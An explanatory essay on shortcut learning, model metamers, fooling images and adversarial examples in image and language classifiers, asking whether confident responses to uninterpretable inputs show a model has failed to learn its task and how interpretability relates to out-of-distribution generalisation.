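# Does a model that responds to inputs people cannot interpret still know its task? Interpretability as a test of generalisation

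## The question and the argument behind it

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "bear" or "teapot". In 2023, neuroscientists at MIT published a picture that one classifier labelled "bear". *Study: Deep neural networks don't see the world the way we do*, an MIT News article, shows it beside the bear photograph the researchers worked from. The picture is a jumble of colourful static with no recognisable animal in it. Most of the time, people shown pictures made this way did not choose the classifier's category. Yet classifiers of this kind sort ordinary photographs roughly as accurately as people do.

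Researchers disagree about what it means when a program confidently labels a picture of static as a bear. Some take it as evidence that the program never learned to recognise bears, and instead learned to detect something else that happens to accompany them in its training photographs. Others reply that the program may have found real regularities that people miss. The answer affects how far to trust a program in places where nobody has tried it. If a confident answer to static warns of failure on, say, a new hospital's scans, engineers have an easy test: they can check whether the program gives confident answers to images that people cannot interpret.

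### How a classifier learns, and how engineers test it

The classifiers in this dispute are neural networks. A neural network is a large formula built from small units called neurons, and Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes each neuron as a weighted sum followed by an activation function. In symbols, a neuron that receives the numbers x₁ to xₙ computes

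a = g(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the w's are adjustable weights, b is an adjustable constant and g is a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line. The result, a, is the neuron's activation. Neurons stand in layers. The first layer receives the brightness and colour of the pixels, each later layer receives the activations of earlier ones, and the last layer produces one score for each category.

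Most classifiers convert these scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The number for a category is the network's confidence in it. High confidence means that the formula strongly favours one category over the others on the list, but that category may still be wrong. The network cannot answer "none of these" unless the designers put that option on the list.

Engineers set a network's weights by training it on batches of examples, each labelled with the right answer. According to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, the training program compares the network's predictions with the labels, adds up the differences into a quantity called the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. After many rounds, the engineers stop adjusting the weights and run the network on a test set of examples kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, so 40 out of 50 is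 80%.

A feature is any property of an input that the network can use to choose its answer. The outline of an ear is a feature, and so is a blue tinge in one corner or a combination of pixel values that no language has a word for. Training strengthens the network's reliance on any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not that feature is a good reason for the answer.

Engineers usually split one collection of examples into a training set and a test set. The source of that collection is the training distribution, so the usual test measures in-distribution generalisation, which is success on new examples from the same source. Out-of-distribution generalisation is success on examples from a different source, such as drawings after training on photographs, or scans from another make of machine. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) makes the same distinction, between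 predicting well under the distribution that produced the training data and handling inputs beyond it. The task is the mapping from inputs to answers that the designers intend, over a stated range of situations that is often wider than the training distribution. For example, someone who orders a bear detector wants it to work in snow, even if the collection contains no images of snow.

### Clever Hans

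The standard example of good test results that mislead is Hans, a horse exhibited in the early 1900s by Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher. Hans answered questions, including sums, by tapping a hoof. An official commission found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied who knew the answer. Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that when Hans had to tap the number shown on a card, 98% of his answers were right if the questioner knew the number and 8% if nobody present knew it. In a series with large blinders, Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. The questioners unintentionally jerked their heads slightly upward as the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw the movement.

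Hans appeared able to calculate as long as the questioner knew the answer and stood in view. Machine-learning researchers call a feature like the head jerk a shortcut. It gives right answers on the training distribution but not across the range of the intended task. Geirhos and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the word for features that help on ordinary tests but fail on systematically different data. The philosopher Florian Boge notes in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2024) that the technical literature calls the resulting problem in neural networks the "Clever Hans Problem".

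Pfungst reached his verdict by removing the cue and watching the performance collapse. His reasoning did not depend on whether people could understand the cue, and a head movement is easy to understand once somebody has noticed it. Those who argue from the bear static seek the same verdict, but they infer from the strangeness of the input what would happen if the situation changed.

### The argument in five steps

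Let C be a category, such as bears, and let x be a particular input, such as the static.

1. The model responds to x as it does to real members of C.
2. People find nothing of C in x.
3. So the model relies on features other than those that make something a C.
4. A model that relies on such features will fail on new kinds of data.
5. So the model has not learned the task.

In *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019) make almost all of this argument. They conjecture that image classifiers learn a "false structure", a rule that agrees with the intended one on the training examples but is simpler and less stable. Their evidence includes images that people cannot recognise but that networks confidently label as natural objects. They argue that a network that had learned the structure people use could not make such mistakes.

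In their thought experiment, a woman in a foreign country is learning the local word for "fire truck" from a large set of pictures. Every picture of a fire truck contains a small horizontal blue line, and no other picture does. She may conclude that the word means "fire truck", but "horizontal blue line", "blue line" and "line" fit the pictures equally well. If the test pictures also contain the line, she can score 100% with the wrong meaning, then drop to zero when somebody erases the line.

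Let M be the set of all relevant images, T the part of M used for training, and f the intended rule. A false structure is a rule g, based on different properties from f, such that g(x) = f(x) for every x in T but g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one x outside T. Thesing and colleagues add that the definition does not specify how bad the error is. One would measure that by the probability of encountering an image on which f and g disagree.

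That last remark applies to the bear static. If the intended answer for static is "not a bear", one such picture proves that the network's rule differs from the intended rule somewhere, but it doesn't show how often the two will differ on pictures that a camera might take. Freiesleben makes the related point that even the best possible predictor has fixed answers only for inputs that the source of the training data can produce. That source may never produce static like this, in which case the training examples don't determine what the network should do with it.

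### What each step has to carry

"Responds as it does to real members" can be a strict or a loose condition. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), the study behind the bear picture, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues started from random noise and altered it until the activations at a chosen stage of the network nearly matched those for the natural photograph. They call such an input a model metamer. Every later stage of the network works from the matched stage, so the final answer matches too. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune searched for unrecognisable images to which a network would give a familiar label with over 99% confidence, and put no condition on its internal activations. Both results satisfy step 1, but the network's response to a metamer is closer to its response to a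 real member.

Step 2 depends on what people are asked and what they already know, since a pattern can look meaningless until somebody names the category. Even if people really do find nothing, step 3 requires two assumptions: that they would have noticed the defining features of a bear if those were present, and that whatever drives the network's answer on static also drives its answer on photographs of bears. A network could use the animal's shape in photographs and respond to something different in noise, which has no such shape. Feather and colleagues conclude from their pictures only that the network treats as equivalent many inputs that human perception does not, which is a more cautious claim than step 3.

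The argument depends mostly on step 4, which predicts that networks will fail because they differ from people. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) share this worry in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They say a classifier "overinterprets" when it finds strong evidence for a category in parts of an image where people find nothing meaningful, and they take this as a sign that it may be fragile in real use. They also state that these patterns are statistically valid in the datasets they studied and are enough on their own for high test accuracy. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, describe features that are highly predictive but brittle and incomprehensible to people. Step 4 is safe if all such features are brittle, but not if some are merely unfamiliar.

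Boge takes that possibility seriously and calls it the "Actually Smart Hans Problem". He imagines a network trained on a vast and poorly understood dataset that learns to use features that hold up well on new cases but for which people do not yet have a concept. Thesing and colleagues think false structures are unstable, but even they allow that the hidden structure might contain information that people miss and might permit predictions that human classification does not. So the argument's strongest proponents do not supply the general rule it needs.

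An argument can also reach step 5 without step 4. Freiesleben describes a common line of thought among machine-learning researchers: people use concepts when they classify pictures or write text, so a network that does the same work must have developed the same concepts. Anyone who accepts this can conclude directly from a network's strange features that it has not learned the task, however well it performs in future. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reasoned similarly about adversarial examples, which are ordinary inputs altered slightly so that a network gives a wrong answer. They concluded that classifiers fooled by these inputs are not learning "the true underlying concepts" but have built a Potemkin village, a handsome front with nothing behind it. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language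 Models*, make the same criticism of language models, the programs behind chatbots, which they find can answer the key questions about a concept correctly without understanding it.

Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. If a task is a mapping from inputs to answers, a network that gave the right answers over the whole intended range would have learned it, even by non-human means. On that definition, using non-human concepts doesn't by itself show that a network hasn't learned its task, so the argument depends on the prediction that such a network will give wrong answers somewhere in that range.

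### The converse claim, and two meanings of "interpretable"

Many people who work on making networks understandable also believe that a model's success will carry over to new data if people can understand how the model decides. For example, *Explainable Deep Classification Models for Domain Generalization* (2020) proposes that algorithms that better mimic the way people reason, or "explain", can help a classifier avoid relying on the peculiarities of a single training dataset.

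This is a separate claim and needs separate evidence. Even if every uninterpretable feature were fragile, many interpretable ones could be fragile too. The blue line in the fire-truck story is easy to understand, but a classifier that used it would fail as soon as the line was gone. However, a person who knew that the classifier used the line could have predicted the failure. This suggests the more modest claim that understanding a model helps people predict where it will succeed or fail.

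Recent work mostly defends the modest version. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, point out that two models can behave identically on a test while one uses a sound procedure and the other a brittle rule of thumb, and they want researchers to look inside the models for the difference. They require explanations that others can test, reproduce and use to make predictions, and they judge that many current ones fall short. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, set the goal of predicting a model's out-of-distribution behaviour from its activations on familiar data.

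The word "interpretable" describes different things in the five-step argument and the converse claim. In the argument, it describes an input or a feature, such as the static or the property to which the network responds, and means that people can find in it the meaning that the network's answer assigns to it. In the converse claim, it describes an explanation of how the network gets from input to answer. A single study can explain a network's answer by pointing to inputs that people cannot interpret. Carter and colleagues use an interpretability method that picks out a small set of pixels sufficient for a classifier's answer, and they acknowledge that it may seem unnatural for such a method to return pixels that look uninterpretable. They want a true report of what the classifier uses, and altering the report to make sense to people would defeat that purpose.

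An explanation can also be easy to read without settling how the model will behave on new inputs. Lee and colleagues imagine a program that translates English into Spanish and must choose a grammatical gender for "the doctor". Suppose that in its training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, and that researchers find a neuron which determines the choice of the masculine article. "This neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" are both clear and both fit every training sentence, but only the first would make the program biased by profession. Researchers can find out which is right only by testing a sentence from outside that data, about a male nurse or a female doctor.

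## What counts as having learned a task, and what a shortcut is

The translation program that detects either doctors or men would get every sentence right in a test drawn from its training data. Whether it has learned when to use the masculine article depends on what "learned" means. Researchers use at least five standards, often without saying which, and a model can meet one and fail another.

### Five standards for having learned a task

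Accuracy on the usual test set is the easiest standard to check. In a toy case from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, a small network is trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the arrangement no longer holds, because it has learned the positions.

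A stricter standard is accuracy under named shifts, where testers state how the new inputs will differ from the training examples, then measure accuracy on them. A rule can pass one such test and fail another. Moons are smaller than stars in the toy pictures, so a program could sort them by counting white pixels. It would pass a test that moves the objects around but fail one that varies their size. Mayo, in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, describes a similar result from the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, who taught people and networks categories that depended on how an object's parts were arranged. Both did well on new objects with the same arrangement. When the experimenters swapped the upper and lower parts, people changed their answers but the networks did not.

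Such tests need a right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* gives white noise as an example of a shift without one, at least for a network trained on photographs. The bear static also has no right answer if "none of these" is not an option.

A third standard is that the model gives the same answers as the intended rule across the whole intended range. This is the standard that fits the definition of a task as a mapping. The two kinds of test above provide evidence that a model meets it, but they can't prove it when the range is large, because testers try only a sample.

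Some people make the separate demand that the model use the same features as the intended rule. A triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, so a program that measures sides and a program that measures angles will always give the same answer about whether a triangle is equilateral. Someone who insists on sides would still reject the second program.

Outside geometry, features seldom match so perfectly, so it matters which one a model uses. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* mentions rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by the colours of its walls but were in fact smelling the paint. Smell worked as well as colour until the experimenters controlled for it, and then the rats' apparent ability disappeared.

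The fifth standard is competence. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows from linguistics the distinction between what a system knows (its competence) and what it does on a given occasion (its performance). Consider a program that adds whole numbers up to 99 by looking up each pair in a stored table. It uses the right features (the two numbers) and is always right within that range, but it has no method of adding. *Just aware enough* (2026) reports a definition by Harding and Sharadin that is meant for such cases. It says that a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". Harding and Sharadin add that the success must not be a coincidence, which guards against mistaking memorised answers for competence.

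A system can be competent at a task and still give wrong answers, so competence is not just a stricter version of the other standards. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) contrasts a student who passes a test by cheating with one who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. Firestone gives the example of infants, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. This suggests that they know more about gravity than their handling of toys shows. Similarly, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a language model may be unable to answer in the format a test requires, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may show that it can do the task.

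Firestone also describes a failure that neither poor eyesight nor an awkward list of labels seems to explain. Other researchers trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, which people find trivial, and all nine scored at or near chance. Labels were not the problem, because the networks and people chose between the same two answers.

Researchers disagree about where the burden of proof lies. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* adapts a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animals in 1903, that a model should not be credited with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its results. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* objects that people who study language models use the distinction between competence and performance almost entirely to discount successes, and hardly ever to excuse failures. Both warnings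 are reasonable, and they apply equally when a model gives a confident answer to static. The answer looks like a failure, but the model may still have learned the task.

### Where shortcuts fit among the possible rules

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* arranges the rules a network might learn in nested groups. The widest group contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as "answer 'star' if there is a white pixel", which can't tell stars from moons because both have white pixels. A smaller group fits the training examples, but some of these rules overfit, meaning they fail on new examples from the same source. A still smaller group also passes the usual test on such new examples. It contains both the intended rule, which also works on data from other sources, and shortcuts, which fail there.

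In the stars and moons example, a network could pass the usual test by using shape, position or the number of white pixels. Its designers had shape in mind, but nothing in the training pictures indicates that. Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on the task. Position would be the right feature for a program meant to report where the object is.

A worked example shows how much a test can reveal. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of cows and camels, and the animal's shape always gives the right label. Cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, so the background agrees with the shape in 95% of the training images. In new images from elsewhere it agrees in only 50%. Since shape always matches the label, a rule that goes by background is right exactly when the two agree:

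accuracy of the background rule = P.

On 1,000 test images from the training distribution, the shape rule should get 1,000 right and the background rule about 950. On 1,000 new images, the shape rule still gets all 1,000 right, but the background rule gets about 500, no better than guessing.

The usual test can tell these rules apart, because they disagree on 5% of its images. The chance that a test of n images includes none of those is 0.95ⁿ, or about 0.6% for 100 images. However, a score of 95% seems excellent unless somebody looks at the errors and notices that they are all cows on sand and camels on grass.

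Now suppose that in the training distribution every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The rules never disagree on these images, so both score 100% on any test drawn from that distribution, however large. To tell which rule the network uses, someone has to photograph a cow on sand, edit a picture, or find out by other means. Mayo states the general principle that a result that agrees with a claim is poor evidence for it if the test was very unlikely to expose the claim as false even if it were false.

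In a third and probably more realistic version of the example, the network can make out the shape only 90% of the time. The background rule is then more accurate than the shape rule on the usual test (95% against 90%), so training for accuracy rewards the shortcut, even though it is less accurate on the new images (50% against 90%).

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) separate these last two situations in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call the failure structural when the shortcut scores better than the intended rule. In their example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged to be cancerous, so a network that ignored it would have scored worse.

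A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models with about the same accuracy on held-out examples from the training distribution. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that training starts with, then determine which model, and therefore which rule, the engineers get.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which the disease spreads and D the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D. This rate is 0.2 if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.4 and D is 5. We therefore cannot distinguish these two cases from early case counts, but the later course of the epidemic depends on β and D separately. D'Amour and colleagues show two fits that match the early data equally well but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

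They then looked for the same effect in neural networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random starting point. On the normal test they averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's normal score barely predicted its score on the pixelated images. A larger network, first trained on a much bigger collection, did far better on average (86.2% and 55.5%), but its copies still varied several times more on the pixelated images than on the normal ones.

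The same thing happened with text when D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 agreed well with human ratings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured how strongly each version linked professions to men or women, and compared this with the real share of women in each profession. These correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some versions relied heavily on gender stereotypes and others much less, but this difference did not show up in how well they matched human ratings.

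Two copies of a model with the same design, data and test score can follow different rules, so evidence about one copy is only partial evidence about another. It can therefore be a mistake to ask whether "BERT" or "ResNet-50" in general has learned a task.

### Which of two cues a network learns

If several rules fit the training data, something other than the data must determine which one the network learns. Hermann and Lampinen studied this in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), using artificial images in which they controlled every cue. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. In some training sets, two of these cues each predicted the label perfectly.

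When two cues both predicted the label, the networks learned one better than the other. Hermann and Lampinen tried to read each cue from the trained networks' activations with a simple formula. They could read colour much better than shape, and shape better than texture. The trained networks favoured the cues that were already easiest to read from an untrained network. Sometimes the other cue even became harder to read than it had been before training, although it predicted the label perfectly.

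In a second experiment, the cues differed in reliability as well as difficulty. Each input was a string of 32 zeros and ones, with an easy cue in one half and a harder cue in the other. A single layer can detect the easy cue, but the hard cue requires combining digits in a way no single layer can. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time. When the easy cue matched it 80% of the time, the network relied on the easy cue, even though this made it less accurate on its own training distribution.

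This experiment shows that a network may not learn the intended feature even when it is the best predictor available. The networks learned the worse rule because it was easier to learn, whereas the shortcut in the cows and camels example scored at least as well as the intended rule. The networks were small and the data artificial, so we should not expect the same 80% threshold elsewhere.

### Texture and shape in photographs

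The best-known claim about cues in real photographs is that image networks go by texture where people go by shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested it with pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, are image networks that apply the same small filters all over a picture.) People and networks sorted 1,280 of these pictures into 16 categories. The usual measure, as *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) sets it out, is

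shape bias = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture)),

where N(shape) counts the answers that match the shape and N(texture) those that match the texture. Answers that match neither drop out. People's shape bias was 95.9% and ResNet-50's was 22.1%.

A network can do fairly well on the ordinary ImageNet test by using texture. One limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show an animal's outline, still had the right label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of pictures. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every training picture in the style of a random painting, which made texture useless as a cue. The small-patch network scored 10.0% on these pictures, even after training on them. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0% after the same training, which also raised its shape bias to 81% and made it more accurate under almost every kind of distortion the researchers tried, except blur.

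Firestone takes this as a sign that the networks could have classified by shape all along, and that their training had never required it. That is true of the networks' design, but less clear for the original network, because the researchers had to replace its weights to get the new behaviour. An engineer about to use the original network needs to know what that network does.

More recent work disputes the texture claim. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the "textures" in the mixed pictures included pieces of outline, and that they filled the background while the shape appeared only once. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing the texture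 from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted pictures did.

Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time instead of making cues compete. They showed 800 photographs, intact or altered, to 20 people and a range of networks. With texture smoothed away, a ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy. When they cut the pictures into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shapes such as ears and wheels, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. A ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62%. They conclude that older networks depended mostly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence.

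One experiment measures which cue a network follows when two conflict, and the other measures how much its performance drops when a cue is missing. The results therefore contradict each other less directly than the papers' titles do. A network might follow texture when shown a cat with elephant skin and still recognise most ordinary cats when texture is removed. Both measurements matter for predicting failures, since a new environment can remove a cue or make it misleading.

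Networks that also learn from text seem closer to people in the features they rely on. Burgert and colleagues found this for models trained on images with captions, and *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift towards shape in networks trained with guidance from language. But a given task may not need the features people use. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite images rely more on texture and networks for medical images more on colour, and texture may well be the right feature for mapping fields and forests. They also cite earlier work in which neither a shape bias nor a texture bias reliably predicted how well a network generalised.

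### Shortcuts in language

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research*, a 2019 review, reports that models given only the second sentence, which should not be enough to decide, did significantly better than always giving the most common answer. Certain words in the datasets were associated with certain answers. The review also describes a task of answering questions in a conversation, where cues from earlier in the conversation were enough to guess the right answer up to 84% of the time.

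These results show that a dataset contains a shortcut, but not that a model which sees both sentences uses it. Testing that requires examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues built such a test in 2019 and called it HANS, after the horse. In half of its sentence pairs, relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not follow from "The judge was thanked by the lawyer", but a model that predicts "follows" whenever the words overlap will get this wrong, because the second sentence contains every word of the first.

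Lee and colleagues describe inference models as brittle on this test. D'Amour and colleagues add that results on tests of this kind vary between copies of BERT that differ only in their random seeds, so training can produce the shortcut but does not always do so. In another dataset, of short arguments, BERT could beat chance by spotting the word "not". According to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, performance dropped to chance when researchers removed such cues.

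Most of these results date from 2018 to 2020 and come from models much weaker than current ones, so we can infer little from them about the size of the effects in a language model of 2026. Finding out which rule a model has learned still requires examples on which the rules give different answers. Lee and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the inference shortcuts, including harder examples and changes to training, but note that people had to discover the shortcuts first, often by chance or intuition.

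### Shortcuts without labels

The models discussed so far learned from labelled examples, but many current systems start from a model trained without task labels, for instance by matching pictures to their captions. Engineers then build classifiers on top of this model, so a shortcut in it can spread to all of them. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such cases in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), later published in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

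Their method takes a model's similarity score for two pictures and divides it among the units in the last layer, then among those in the layer before, and so on back to pairs of regions in the two pictures. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the internet, rated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. In photographs of fish, the models they tested responded to the people and not to the fish. A medical version of CLIP matched chest X-rays of COVID cases by the writing on the scans.

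Kauffmann and colleagues then put the logo on every truck picture, so that it no longer helped tell the trucks apart, and the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. When they kept only the fish pictures with people in them, the accuracy of a classifier built on another model, BarlowTwins, fell from 83.1% to 75.6%. The CLIP classifier still got four trucks in five right, so it must also have been using something besides the logo. When the researchers removed the parts of CLIP that responded most strongly to text, accuracy with the logos present went back up to 85.0%.

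In one of their cases, a model used a cue that people would not recognise. They built a simple detector for factory defects, which measures how far each picture is, pixel by pixel, from pictures of good products. It scored 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed defects and false alarms. But it relied partly on very fine pixel variation in the background, where there was no defect. When the researchers shrank the test pictures with a different program, which smoothed them slightly, the score dropped to 0.80 and the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the picture quality had improved. A version that blurred each picture before measuring it scored 0.93 under the new conditions.

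### Understandable features that fail

These cases let us compare whether people can understand a feature with whether it still predicts the category on new data. People understand a feature, in this sense, if they can say what it is and why it might go with the category once it is pointed out to them. For example, a patch of grass doesn't look like a cow, but people can see why a program might answer "cow" when shown one.

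| | Holds up on new data | Fails on new data |
|---|---|---|
| **People can understand it** | The shape of a star or moon, when position and size vary | Grass behind cows; a logo on garbage trucks; the word "not" in an argument; overlapping words in HANS |
| **People cannot understand it** | Boge's "Actually Smart Hans": a reliable feature for which people have no concept | Fine background variation in the factory pictures |

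The argument from the bear static holds only if the bottom left box is empty, or nearly so. Boge's case is imagined, so nothing in this section settles whether it is. The belief that understandable models generalise holds only if the top right box is nearly empty. That box is the fullest of the four, because most of the shortcuts that researchers have documented are easy for people to recognise.

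The shortcuts researchers have found may not be typical, because researchers often find a shortcut by guessing what it might be and testing for it, and people can only guess at features they have thought of. Kauffmann and colleagues found the background variation with a method that didn't require guessing. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* mentions others that are hard to see, including high-frequency patterns that are almost invisible.

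Understanding a feature still helps people predict where a model will fail. They can predict that the grass rule will fail on beaches because they know cows sometimes walk there. To predict the factory detector's failure, they would have had to know that a different resizing program removes fine pixel variation and that the detector depended on that variation.

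## Inputs a model recognises and people do not

The argument from the bear static depends on an input that the network labels "bear" and people cannot recognise. Researchers make three kinds of artificial input on which networks and people disagree, but only the first two in this table fit that description.

| | What people see | The network's label | The network's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
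| **Unrecognisable image with a confident label** | Nothing they would name as the category | The category, with high confidence | Any that lead to that label |
| **Model metamer** | Often only noise, if the match is at a late stage | The same as for a particular natural image | Nearly the same as for that image, from the chosen stage onwards |
| **Adversarial example** | The original image, apparently unchanged | Different from the original's label | Different enough to change the label |

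A network is invariant to a change if the change leaves its activations the same. Metamers reveal invariances that people lack, because inputs that look very different to people produce almost the same activations in the network. Adversarial examples instead reveal a sensitivity to changes that people cannot see. Nguyen and colleagues describe a case in which an invisible change to a photograph of a lion made a network label it "library".

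A network can be too sensitive to changes that don't affect an image's category and also too insensitive to changes that do. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that they could change the category-defining content of almost any image from ImageNet or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, without changing the network's hidden activations. Reducing the first fault can make the second worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to withstand small changes were more likely than ordinary ones to keep their old answer when a change had altered the correct one.

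### Confident labels for unrecognisable images

Nguyen and colleagues made their images with a program modelled on evolution. It altered images at random and kept a new one whenever the network placed it in some category more confidently than it had placed any earlier image there. In one version the program altered individual pixels, which produced static. In another it altered a formula that turns each pixel's position into a colour, which tends to produce symmetrical or repeating patterns.

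A network for handwritten digits was easy to mislead. Within 50 generations, every run produced unrecognisable images that the network labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, was harder to mislead. After 20,000 generations of altering single pixels, its median confidence across 1,000 categories was only 21.59%, although its confidence reached 99% for 45 of them. With the patterned images, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for natural photographs.

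Many of the patterned images contained features of their category. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. People would not have named these objects unprompted, but once they knew the label they could often begin to see why it applied. When the researchers erased some of the repeated elements, the network's confidence fell slightly for many images. They concluded that the networks learn small and medium-sized parts more than the overall structure of an object. This fits later evidence that older networks depended mostly on local shape.

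If the patterns contain real features of a category, other networks should respond to them too, and to some extent they did. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting point gave the same label to 64.4% of the patterned images, although both were at least 99% confident for only 6.1%. GoogLeNet, which has a different design, gave the same label as AlexNet to about a fifth of the images. With 1,000 categories, chance would produce far less agreement.

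Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the high confidence comes from the way these classifiers divide up the space of possible images. Training places the boundaries between categories, but doesn't teach the network how common each kind of input is. For example, suppose a network sorts animals by a single number x, that cats lie near −1 and dogs near 1, and that

confidence in "dog" = 1 / (1 + e⁻³ˣ).

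The model's confidence is about 95% at x = 1, among the dogs, and over 99.999% at x = 4, where there are no dogs. Confidence rises with distance from the boundary, even when the input also moves away from every training example. A model that also estimated how probable the input was could lower its confidence there.

The researchers also tried adding a category for misleading images and retraining. This did not protect the digit network, which newly evolved images could still fool after 15 rounds. It helped the ImageNet network, where the median confidence for new images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures into the new category. People had bred those pictures using the same kind of pattern formula as the misleading images, so the network had partly learned to detect how a picture was made, whether or not it showed anything.

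### How to make a metamer

Feather and colleagues make a metamer as follows:

1. Run the network on a natural image and record the activations at the chosen stage. Call this list of numbers A.
2. Create a new image of random noise.
3. Run the network on the new image and record its activations at the same stage, A′. Compute the mismatch, ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖.
4. Calculate, for every pixel, which direction of change would reduce the mismatch, and move all the pixels a small step that way. Leave the network's weights alone.
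5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 24,000 rounds, halving the maximum step size after every 3,000.

The bars mean the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If A is (3, 4) and A′ is (3, 3.9), the mismatch is 0.1 / 5, or 2%. The method also works for sound, with the values of a sound wave in place of pixels.

The mismatch never quite reaches zero, so the researchers checked each metamer in two ways before showing it to anyone. First, they compared its activations with the original's using two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio. On all three measures, the match had to be better than chance, which they estimated from a million random pairs of training examples. Second, the network had to give the metamer the same label as the original.

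Nearly every classifier has metamers, simply because it turns a large input into a few scores. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, express this as a formula. Let d be the number of values in the input and r the number of independent directions in which a tiny change to the input alters the activations. Then there are

d − r

independent directions in which a tiny change makes practically no difference. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the last stage of an ImageNet network has 1,000 scores. That leaves at least 149,528 directions in which the picture can change slightly without affecting the scores. A network can't be blamed for having metamers, then, and the interesting question is what they look like to people.

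### What people recognised

Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) first tested whether people could recognise metamers from image and speech networks. People could recognise those from the early layers but not those from the deepest ones.

The larger study in 2023 used 400 photographs from 16 everyday categories, such as bears, boats and chairs. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. People had classified about 89% of natural images correctly in an earlier laboratory version of the task, and the online participants did at least as well.

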